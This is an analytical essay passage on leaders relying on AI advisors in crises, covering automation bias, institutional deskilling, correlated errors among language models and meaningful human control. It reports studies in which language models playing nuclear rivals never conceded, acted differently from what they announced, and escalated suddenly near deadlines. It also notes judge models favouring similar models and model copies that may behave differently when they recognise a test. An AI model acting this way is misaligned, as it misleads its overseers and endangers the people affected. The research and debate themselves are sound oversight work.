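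A government could therefore use exercises to find out which of its leaders improve on their AI advisor's recommendations and which merely approve them. Personality tests would be a poor substitute, since Swaroop and colleagues found only weak signs that such tests predicted who would over-rely on the AI.

A leader whose involvement lowers accuracy may still have a reason to stay involved, because a government would have to decide for itself what counts as a good answer. In all these experiments, the researchers had decided that in advance.

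### An advisor that argues for its recommendation

An AI advisor can explain why a leader should accept its plan. Marusich and colleagues tested whether such explanations help. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned above a certain income, and was right roughly 70 per cent of the time. The 320 participants saw either its prediction alone or the prediction with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

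Explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not meaningfully change their accuracy. The more persuasive explanations may also have slowed people down and made it harder for them to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, though Marusich and colleagues treat these findings as exploratory. Any delay would be longer than they measured, because they started timing only after the whole explanation had appeared on the screen. A leader with little time to decide could spend some of it reading an explanation that made her more likely to agree with the AI without improving her accuracy.

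The participants were members of the public making low-stakes judgments, so an experienced minister with several advisers might resist better. But Marusich and colleagues cite one experiment in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human in conversation, and another in which explanations designed to mislead were more persuasive than accurate ones. A model can also argue strongly for a low-confidence prediction, so a leader can't take an advisor's strong argument as a sign that its recommendation is good.

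Expertise may protect people less from wrong AI advice when the AI gives its reasoning. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compares tutors with online participants on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave only a wrong label, the tutors were wrong about two-thirds of the time and the online participants about three-quarters of the time. When it gave only its reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly.

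A leader still needs reasons, because a bare instruction to cut the power gives her nothing to check. In the alien experiment, each explanation named one intermediate symptom that led to the AI's recommendation, and people could check it against the rules on the screen. An advisor to a government could likewise list a few facts that would make its plan wrong, such as a second power supply at the data centre, so that staff could look for them.

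### Blaming the wrong advice

Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, used a naval battle game to study whether people learn from bad decisions. Players divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI advised on defence and another on attack. Players made a decision once a minute for up to seven minutes, with 30 seconds for each, and learned their final score only at the end.

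The defence advisor tended to recommend sending aircraft immediately and in a group, although players did best when they sent them later and gradually. After a bad result, players often delayed their attacks rather than their defence, but this had much less effect on the score. Parakh and Feigh think people associated losing with too little defence and held aircraft back, without seeing that the timing of their defence was the problem.

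The researchers analysed only 26 players and used changes in their tactics to infer what they blamed. Every player had the same 30 seconds, so the game doesn't show whether more time would have helped. Still, the result suggests that a government running crisis exercises with several AI advisors should tell leaders which decision went wrong and which advice led to it, because a final score alone could teach them to distrust the wrong advisor.

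### Can training and design make up for lost time?

In the alien experiment, having people answer before they saw the AI's advice offset most of the timer's effect. Under time pressure, these people followed 44 per cent of the poor recommendations, close to the 41 per cent followed by people who saw the advice first but had no timer. Answering first took about a third longer per puzzle, 55 seconds instead of 41.

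This delay might not add any time to a leader's decision. In the 12-hour example, the AI takes two hours to analyse the situation, and she could use that time to write down her provisional choice and what would change her mind. Her first answer would be rough, since people alone need 96 hours for the analysis, but she could compare it with the AI's plan.

In an exploratory analysis of hard, timed puzzles, answering before seeing the AI's advice raised the scores of people prone to over-reliance from 55 to 70. Others scored about the same either way but finished sooner when they saw the advice first. Leaders also need enough time to reconsider after they see the advice. Swaroop and colleagues cite research in which people with less time to revise their first answer usually relied on the AI less. A leader who is short of time might therefore ignore a sound warning, as the crew of the Vincennes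 did.

The evidence that training helps is weaker but encouraging. The cadets followed less bad advice than the public, and Rosbach and colleagues found that experienced pathologists depended less on the AI, though neither result proves that training was the cause. Training may also become harder as AI improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Leaders whose advisor rarely fails get little practice at noticing its mistakes, so exercises would need to include deliberate ones. Their staff would also need to keep the skills to recognise them.

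Training and good design can therefore help people a lot in judging advice that they can check before the deadline. An alien's symptoms take under a minute to check, and an aircraft's wings take only a few seconds. A leader with five hours to assess 96 hours' worth of analysis could check a few important facts but would have to trust most of the rest.

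## Can an institution recover expertise it has handed to AI?

A leader with five hours to check an AI's analysis can check more of it if her staff can still do some of that work without the AI. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill, in a person or an institution, because a machine now does the work. It could reinforce itself. Staff who do less analysis get worse at it, which makes overruling the AI advisor riskier. The leader then follows the advisor more often and gives it more to do, so her staff practise even less. Eventually there could be nobody able to tell her when to refuse its advice, even though she still has the right to.

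Experiments and field studies support parts of this account for individuals, but there is much less evidence about whole institutions. An institution's recovery depends a lot on how quickly its people can relearn what they have lost.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described how operators lose skill in industrial plants where a computer normally controls the process and a human takes over when something goes wrong. Operators who have only been watching lose the fine timing that manual control needs. But they usually have to take over because the plant is behaving oddly, which calls for more skill than normal operation does.

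Knowledge fades too. Bainbridge argued that people can quickly recall only what they use often, and that they learn how a plant behaves by operating it and seeing the results. She reported concern that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that nobody could expect later generations to have the same skills.

Even skilled operators need time to catch up. Those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in without warning has very little information to act on. A government's staff would have the same difficulty if they left an AI to follow a crisis for weeks and then had to judge its plan in an afternoon.

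Bainbridge also doubted that operators could properly check a computer installed because it makes better decisions than they do. They can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and she called checking it an "impossible task". A leader with a few hours to assess days' worth of analysis is in much the same position. The leader is worse off in one respect, because a government may never have faced a crisis like the one it is preparing for, whereas operators in a plant with frequent alarms get plenty of practice.

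### How fast could skill fall and return?

A simple model gives a sense of the timing. Let *S* be an institution's skill at analysing a crisis without AI, from 0 (none) to 1 (as good as it could be), and let *u* be the share of the analysis it delegates. Each year the institution gains *μ*(1 − *u*)(1 − *S*) in skill from the work it still does, and loses *δuS* through the work it no longer does. The rates *μ* and *δ* set how fast people learn and forget. If *u* stays the same, skill settles where gains equal losses:

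*S* = *μ*(1 − *u*) / [*μ*(1 − *u*) + *δu*].

With the invented rates *μ* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.2, an institution that delegates a tenth of its analysis settles at a skill of about 0.82, and one that delegates nine-tenths settles at about 0.05. If the first institution suddenly starts delegating nine-tenths, half of the fall in skill takes about 3.3 years. If it later goes back to delegating a tenth, half of the recovery takes about six years.

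*The Comfort Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a similar model in which a person delegates 3 per cent of a skill each day and practises 1 per cent, and their ability settles at about a quarter of its peak. At those rates, half the loss would occur within 17 days, which is hard to believe of an experienced professional. The essay presents the direction of the change as more certain than its speed. Nobody has measured either rate for a government's crisis staff.

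In the model so far, an institution that takes its work back always regains its skill, however slowly. A ratchet, in which lost skill does not return, also requires delegation to rise as skill falls. Suppose the institution delegates a tenth of its analysis while its skill is at least 0.5, but nine-tenths once its skill drops below that, because its own work is no longer good enough. Then an emergency makes it delegate nine-tenths. If the emergency lasts two years, its skill falls to 0.55, and it can go back to delegating a tenth. If the emergency lasts three years, its skill falls to 0.46, so under its rule it keeps delegating nine-tenths, and its skill sinks towards 0.05. To recover from there, it would have to break the rule and do most of its own analysis for seven or eight years before its skill passed 0.5 again.

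The sharp cut-off is invented too. A gentler rule sets delegation equal to the skill the institution lacks, so *u* = 1 − *S*. The yearly change in skill is then (*μ* − *δ*)*S*(1 − *S*). If people forget faster than they learn (*δ* > *μ*), skill falls towards zero from any starting point below 1, but if they learn faster, it rises from any starting point above zero.

### Doctors who went back to working without AI

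The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. A computer switched the AI on or off depending on the day, so doctors still did some examinations without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before it was introduced with those done in the three months after.

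The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but other things also changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more people from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many examinations. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further objections, including that the number of advanced adenomas the doctors found did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

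Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, fewer than before AI was introduced, though this difference could be chance. A change in patients or a heavier workload might have lowered detection both with and without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study.

A later Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of patients at the start, 26.7 per cent with AI and 27.2 per cent after its removal. For the seven inexperienced doctors, the rates were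 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. Neither group was significantly worse at the end than at the start.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI, which would be good news for an institution that wanted its expertise back. But the middle phase covered only examinations with AI, so the trial can't show whether the doctors got worse and recovered or never got worse at all. The trial also doesn't rule out a lasting loss, because the results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a final rate as low as about 23 per cent, a fall almost as large as the one in Poland.

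Doctors do colonoscopies often, so even one who had become careless would have many chances to improve, far more than a government's crisis analysts would get.

### Staff who never learn

The endoscopists had the skill before the AI arrived, but new staff might never acquire it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

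The AI group scored about four points lower on the 27-point quiz, or roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation, and did not finish significantly faster on average. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need when they check an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

How people used the AI seemed to matter a great deal. Four participants who had it write all the code finished in about 19.5 minutes and scored 39 per cent. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result took 24 minutes and scored 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the best scorers may have been the most curious. Another four began with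 a question or two but ended up handing over all the coding, which is consistent with the start of the feedback loop.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern for logic puzzles. People could ask for AI help in the middle part of the experiment, and they asked more often when it cost them less. Once the help was gone, those who had asked for it did worse than those who hadn't. This comparison is weaker than one between random groups, because people who find puzzles hard are more likely to ask for help.

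Both experiments were short, whereas a junior analyst has years to learn. They are still more relevant than the colonoscopy studies to a contest between powerful AI systems, because nobody has yet had the chance to become good at analysing such a contest. If an AI does this analysis from the beginning, a government will have no expertise to recover.

### A year in a cancer service

For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues spent a year with staff who plan radiation treatment at a hospital system with five sites. The 42 participants were 34 clinical specialists and eight administrators. A new AI system proposed the radiation doses, and specialists reviewed and adjusted them. Planning became 15 per cent faster, and the plans improved slightly.

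Some specialists became uneasy within a few months. One said his intuition was "rusting" because he sensed less often that something was wrong with a plan. Another, who used to draw up three or four candidate plans by hand, often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's. By the ninth month, at least three planners said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without AI, they took longer than they used to.

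This is weak evidence of lost skill, because the exercise was informal and most of the other evidence is self-reported. The researchers also changed the system during the year, adding a record of who had made each earlier decision and why, after staff asked for help judging when to rely on the AI.

The study is more useful for showing why an institution might not act on such warnings. When one specialist argued for time to practise by hand, an administrator replied that this would be hard to sell when the department was 15 per cent faster. The measures that managers watched had all improved. One planner said that without the AI she would struggle to keep up with her caseload. Faster planning had let the hospital treat more patients, so going back to planning by hand could mean treating fewer. An institution can therefore become dependent on AI even if its specialists keep all their skills.

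### Smaller staffs and missing juniors

The colonoscopy and programming studies measured individuals, and the cancer study mostly recorded what individuals reported. None tested whether an institution could still do its work without AI. Institutions can lose that ability in ways that tests of individuals would miss.

An institution can lose the ability to work without AI by employing fewer people. A War on the Rocks article proposes smaller military headquarters in which AI does much of the work of collecting information and assembling briefings. The proposal would cut more of the officers who produce information than of the experienced officers who can challenge it. The article suggests trying this in one headquarters first. It also warns that a small staff may not cope if it loses a section chief during a crisis, and that officers who no longer plan without machines may be unable to when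 the network fails. The 20 people who used Maven to match a far larger targeting cell could not do the same work by hand, however skilled they are.

The proposal could also undermine itself over time, because many officers learn to recognise a bad estimate by producing estimates when they are junior. If AI takes over that work, the headquarters will run well for as long as its present experts stay. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current data on AI use show how people apply their existing skills much better than they show whether people are forming new ones. A government could therefore see excellent results every year and not notice the loss of expertise until its senior analysts retired.

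Some of the experts' knowledge would leave with them. Much expertise is *tacit*, meaning that people can use it but can't fully write it down. Newcomers acquire it by working beside someone who has it. The earlier model doesn't include this. If learning also requires experts to learn from, the yearly gain in skill becomes *μ*(1 − *u*)*S*(1 − *S*), which is very small when few experts remain. With the same rates and a tenth of the work delegated, raising skill from 0.05 to 0.1 takes about 11 years, instead of less than one. If skill falls to zero, it returns only if someone brings it in from outside.

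A government could raise its skill far more quickly by hiring experts than by training them. It could recall retired analysts or recruit from universities, companies and allies. In the example with the cut-off at 0.5, hiring enough experts to raise skill above that level would put the institution back on the path to 0.82. This works only if other employers have kept people in practice. If they all delegated the same work to AI at the same time, few experts would be left to hire.

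### Keeping people in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them practice on a simulator if that was impossible. Operators may be willing to do this, since at one plant she knew of, they switched to manual control at night unless managers were there to stop them. In the cancer service, one specialist made at least one plan a week without AI, and a physicist had colleagues predict the AI's output before running it, with a free coffee for the closest guess.

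A government could use the same methods. Its analysts could write their own assessment of an event before reading the AI's, or work on the event in parallel with the AI. Neither method has to delay a decision, because the leader can use the AI's analysis while her staff finish theirs. But the government would have to pay salaries for work that usually doesn't change the decision, and its finance ministry will find that as hard to accept as the hospital's administrator did.

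Occasional drills may not be enough. At the invented rates, skill stays above 0.5 only if the institution does more than two-thirds of its own analysis. Well-chosen exercises could lower that share by teaching more per hour than routine work does, but no simulator can contain a fault its designers haven't imagined. Bainbridge therefore advised teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems. She added that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

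Military writers have proposed similar measures. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, want academies to make officers explain their reasoning in writing, practise arguing against a proposed course of action, and keep a way of working without digital systems. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026), a former White House and Pentagon staff officer, thinks agencies can automate much of their staff work but warns that going too far will weaken their employees' critical thinking. Neither article tests how much practice would prevent this decline.

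An institution also needs to know whether its measures are working, which it can't tell from work produced with AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site and compared their records with entry to contests that ban AI. The results suggest that the contests admit people who use AI to support their practice and screen out those who use it to replace practice. Regular tests without AI could make the same distinction among a government's analysts, and would show when a skill was fading while some people could still teach it.

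### Skills that no longer matter

Institutions regularly let skills lapse, often for good reasons. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) points out that if AI becomes more reliable, it will matter less that doctors lack the skills of earlier generations. On this view, whether to preserve a skill depends on how likely the AI is to fail, how long the failure would last, and how urgent the task would be in the meantime. A government that can rely on several independent systems to sort satellite images has little reason to keep hundreds of people who can do it by eye.

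This reasoning works best for breakdowns, which are obvious when they happen. An advisor can also run perfectly but recommend the wrong thing or leave out a good option. To guard against that, a government needs people who can ask what is missing from an analysis and recognise a weak answer.

It is still unclear whether people can learn to do that without producing analyses themselves. Bainbridge's account suggests that they can't, because understanding comes from acting and seeing what happens. The two programmers who let the AI write their code and then questioned it closely are slight evidence that people can. If those two are typical, a government could let AI do most of the analysis and still train good critics, as long as it gave them time to ask questions. If Bainbridge is right, the government would have to keep paying people to do work that the AI does faster and usually better.

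## Do AI advisors miss the same things as the rival systems they assess?

A government whose own analysts are out of practice could use a second AI to check the first, but this helps only if the second detects what the first missed. Researchers have found that language models from competing companies make *correlated errors*, meaning that they get the same cases wrong more often than would happen by chance. A rival system may also run on a model similar to the advisor's, so it could share the advisor's faults even if the two aren't colluding.

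AI advisors that share a fault can make the same mistake, and a leader may then take their agreement as confirmation. For example, if two advisors both fail to notice that a rival's data centre has a second power supply, the leader hears the same wrong report twice.

An advisor can also share errors with the rival. If the rival offers a deal based on a mistaken forecast, an advisor that would have made the same forecast will probably miss the mistake. Some shared errors are harmless. If neither the advisor nor the rival sees a particular way to attack a power station, the rival won't attack it that way. Shared errors are most dangerous when the advisor has to check the rival's claims.

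Favouritism is a separate problem. An advisor may rate a plan too highly because it resembles what the advisor would have written, even if the advisor could have spotted the plan's faults.

### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose each of two advisors misses 10 per cent of threats. If their misses are independent, both miss 1 per cent. More generally, if each misses a proportion *p* and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the proportion both miss is

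*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If two advisors each miss 10 per cent of threats and their misses have a correlation of 0.6, both miss 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 6.4 per cent, of threats. The second advisor then catches only about a third of the threats the first one misses, compared with nine-tenths if their misses were independent.

A standard formula converts *n* equally correlated advisors into an equivalent number of independent ones:

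*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

| Correlation | Threats that two advisors both miss | What five advisors are worth |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.0% | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 2.8 |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 1.2 |

At a correlation of 0.6, even a thousand advisors would be worth less than 1.7 independent ones.

The formula describes how much random error remains after averaging. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, warn that it doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right. It also can't show how often every advisor will miss the same threat. If five advisors respond identically to 60 per cent of threats and independently to the rest, all five miss 6.0 per cent. If threats instead vary more smoothly in how hard they are to detect, all five can miss only 3.6 per cent, even with the same correlation between each pair. If their misses were independent,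 all five would miss one threat in 100,000.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs of models can't determine the share of problems that every model fails, and then measures that share for 67 models. All 67 failed on the same 5.2 per cent of a set of maths problems, whereas the correlations predicted 2.3 per cent. The result rests on only 17 problems, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

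### How alike are the models?

Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are usually right. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues therefore used a score that is zero when two models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. They sorted 130 openly available models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were.

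Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Sharing a developer raised agreement by only two to seven percentage points. Pairs of more accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different developers.

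Hossain and colleagues asked three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which of two answers to a question was better. The models were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time on the main set of questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. The task is similar to deciding which of two accounts of a crisis to believe, though it is very different from detecting a threat.

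Forecasting is closer to an advisor's work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, which made the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. It cites earlier research in which the correlation among human forecasters was usually 0.1 to 0.3, but people answering the same 568 questions might have made more similar errors. An advisor would also have to make rough numerical estimates, such as how soon a rival can replace lost computing power. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), errors on estimates of this general kind had a correlation of 0.59 between different models, so 30 models would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

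Some comparisons are more encouraging. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks and found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude's errors and Gemini's, although several other models were nearly interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.90. Claude and Gemini were also the two best performers, so strong models don't necessarily make the same errors.

### Where the shared errors come from

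Developers train their models on much of the same text and adjust them with similar methods. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models' answers are less varied than the material they learned from, and that different models lose variety in similar ways. It also cites research that attributes this loss to training on human preferences. But this training probably doesn't fully explain correlated errors. When Hossain and colleagues put three small models through one form of preference training, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

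Models can also learn from each other, because developers increasingly use one model to label training data for another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones. The larger models still correctly answered 72 per cent of the questions that the smaller ones got wrong but that the larger ones could learn to answer from correct labels, so a model that learns from another doesn't necessarily copy all its mistakes. But these were small models doing standard language tasks, and nobody outside the leading companies knows exactly how much those companies' models have learned from one another.

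Two models can fail on the same questions because those questions are hard, even if the models were trained differently and have little else in common. The same thing happens with conventional software. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported a test of 27 programs that students had written independently from the same specification. Across a million test cases, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their faults were independent, partly because some parts of the task were hard for everyone.

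*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the kind of leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues had used, but allowed for the difficulty of each question. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models looked slightly less alike than chance would predict. But Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model had the same flaw, the questions that exposed it would simply look hard. When they included only OpenAI's models, the models hardly seemed alike, and the similarity showed up only as they added models from elsewhere.

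When a leader has missed a threat, what she should do next time depends on why it was missed. If the error came from her AI advisor's training, a differently trained advisor may catch it. If the threat is hard for any system to recognise from the available data, she needs better data.

### Judging a system like itself

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge whether answers from 39 models were correct, without giving them the right answers. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models similar to itself, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. For example, one of the larger Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba marked a small Qwen model as correct 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67 per cent. But on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the Llama model got 51 per cent right and the small Qwen model 41 per cent.

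This could equally be favouritism or shared ignorance. A judge that gets a question wrong will mark the same wrong answer correct, whichever model gives it. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason, particularly models from the same company. To isolate favouritism, researchers would need cases in which the judge reliably answers the question correctly itself but still prefers a similar model's wrong answer.

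For a government, either problem would make a rival's plan look sounder or more reasonable than it is. METR's AI readers may have had a related fault, since they often took on the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. A rival that knew which model its opponent used could also test deceptive messages on its own copy until one worked. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate leading AI systems, and worry that leaders who overlook this will rely too heavily on these systems in a crisis.

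### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, the two models in a game assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move and announced what they intended to do. Each then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

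None of the three models ever chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something, even when it was losing. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. Payne also cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. An advisor that avoids concessions might leave a bargain off its list of options, and a second developer's model might not add it. If a rival's AI also avoided concessions, both sides could keep escalating while each waited for the other to back down.

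The models misread their opponents in different ways. On Payne's escalation scale, which runs to 1,000, GPT-5.2 expected opponents to be 43 points less aggressive than they were, on average, while Gemini expected them to be 55 points more aggressive. Claude's overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out. A leader who consulted both GPT-5.2 and Gemini might therefore have got a better forecast than from either alone, although the two models did not face the same set of opponents.

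Claude and Gemini both took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign that it would hold back, and both lost games when it suddenly escalated near a deadline. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit, where its most aggressive move was typically at 175 on the scale, but in games with a deadline that move was typically at 900. Gemini once noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only another threat.

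The games are limited evidence. There were only 21, and those with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't be sure that time pressure caused the change. The models are older than the ones Hossain and colleagues tested. They also played leaders rather than advisors, and a human leader might have conceded.

### Could a similar model predict the rival better?

In some games, GPT-5.2 misjudged Claude by assuming that it reasoned as GPT-5.2 did. Claude often went further than it had announced, and GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control, but it was a deliberate strategy. If a rival did reason like the advisor, though, the advisor could often predict the rival's actions correctly by asking itself what it would do in the same position.

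*Looking Inward* (2024) gives this idea some support. A model trained to predict its own behaviour generally did better than a different model trained to predict the same behaviour. But the advantage disappeared when researchers asked whether a model would give in to a biasing opinion, or change its answer if a user replied "Are you sure?" A government would particularly want to know how a rival responds to such pressure.

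Those experiments also tested models predicting themselves. But a rival that began as the same model might since have had more training, different instructions and months of experience that the advisor has no information about.

A government could get much of the benefit of a similar advisor without relying on one. If it could obtain the rival's model, it could run copies through many possible crises and have a different AI, or its own staff, interpret the results. This would be easiest with models that anyone can download. The government would first have to find out which model the rival used, and the copies might behave differently if they recognised the test.

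### Choosing advisors that fail differently

An organisation that uses one model for everything has an *algorithmic monoculture*, in which a single algorithm makes all the decisions of a certain type. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat fear that this will deprive armies of the variety of thinking they need to recognise deception and surprise. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think critics have exaggerated the danger. But their main example is hiring, where the number of jobs is fixed, so employers who share an algorithm reject no more people overall than employers who use different ones. The number of threats a government can miss has no similar limit. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a monoculture loses the benefit of combining varied judgments, but add that faults may be easier to find when there is only one algorithm to examine.

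Buying advisors from several developers may provide less of that variety than a government would hope. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Changing the instructions did not reliably help either, so two copies of one model arguing opposite sides might still miss the same fact.

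Adding five weaker, small open models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But on the main set of questions, the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 per cent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set, about safety, the mixed group did better, scoring 71.3 per cent compared with 68.0 per cent for those three models. A government might do best to let weaker models raise questions without giving them an equal vote.

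More advisors also mean more false alarms. If five independent advisors each raise a false alarm on 10 per cent of quiet days, the leader will hear at least one on 41 per cent of those days. Investigating these alarms takes time she may not have.

Using different methods can make advisors less likely to share the same errors. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models turn descriptions of programming tasks into precise specifications, using either one formal language or two. When two specifications were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2 per cent of the time with one language and 21.9 per cent with two. On a second set of tasks, the figure fell from 10.1 to 5.7 per cent. Giving advisors different data might help more. For example, one could monitor network traffic while another monitored electricity use. If both relied on the same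 sensor, a rival could fool them by tampering with it, however different their models were.

Human analysts are another source of variety, if they have kept up their skills. But they learned from much of the same culture that produced the models' training data. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing a single word in a simple everyday problem could cause people and 46 open models to make similar mistakes.

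A government can test any combination of advisors on past cases and exercises, as Hossain and colleagues recommend. If two independent advisors each miss 10 per cent of 100 known threats, they should both miss about one of the same threats. If they both miss the same six, the second adds little. A good result on familiar threats would not prove that the advisors will stay independent in a new kind of crisis.

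Physical evidence is the best check on questions of fact. If an engineer reports that a second power line is live, any mistake in the report probably won't come from how an AI was trained. But no engineer can tell a leader whether a rival will hold back as it did last time, and Claude and Gemini both got this wrong about GPT-5.2.

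## What would count as human control over an AI-advised strategic decision?

A leader with a few hours to act can't check everything an AI advisor tells her, so a useful standard of human control has to specify how much checking is enough. The best-developed candidate is *meaningful human control*, which defines when a person truly governs what an automated system does. Campaigners, diplomats and philosophers devised it for weapons that choose their own targets. Much of it carries over to strategic advice, except for any test applied only at the moment of approval.

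### Tracking and tracing

Article 36 (2025), the British organisation that brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the weapons debate in 2013, lists several elements of such control. People must make informed moral and legal judgments and take responsibility for them. The weapon must be predictable and reliable, and people must be able to trace and explain what it does. There must be limits on what it can attack, where and for how long, and it must not change without human control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the organisation regards the phrase as shorthand that needs specific obligations to give it substance.

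The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more general account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Their *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant facts around it and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. If those people want to spare ambulances, the system must act differently when an ambulance appears. Their *tracing* condition requires that people can trace the system's actions to at least one person involved in designing or using it. That person must understand what the system can do and that others may justly hold them responsible for the results.

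Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, so a system that runs alone could meet both. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on, however, might not meet either. This seriously challenges step 6 of the delegation trap, which holds that an action an AI has analysed and carried out is not an independent human action. On this account, people could still control the action if the AI followed their reasons and one of them understood it well enough to answer for it.

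A government could test tracking by changing a reason and seeing whether the advice changes. For example, it could tell its advisor that a hospital has no backup generator and see whether the advisor still recommends cutting the power. In a similar experiment, Park varied the circumstances of a decision and found that some models kept recommending the same option.

Passing that test would show less about human control for strategic advice than for a weapon. A commander usually knows beforehand what a weapon should spare, but a leader may not decide how many hospital blackouts she would accept until she reads the advisor's briefing. If the briefing shapes that limit, as Mitelut and colleagues would expect, the advisor can follow her reasons perfectly even though she had little say in them. She could guard against this by writing down her aims and limits before reading the briefing.

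Tracing is also difficult because there may be no one who understands enough to answer for the whole plan. The developer's engineers know how they trained the model, the government's analysts know what data it received, and the leader knows what the country has at stake.

### What governments have agreed

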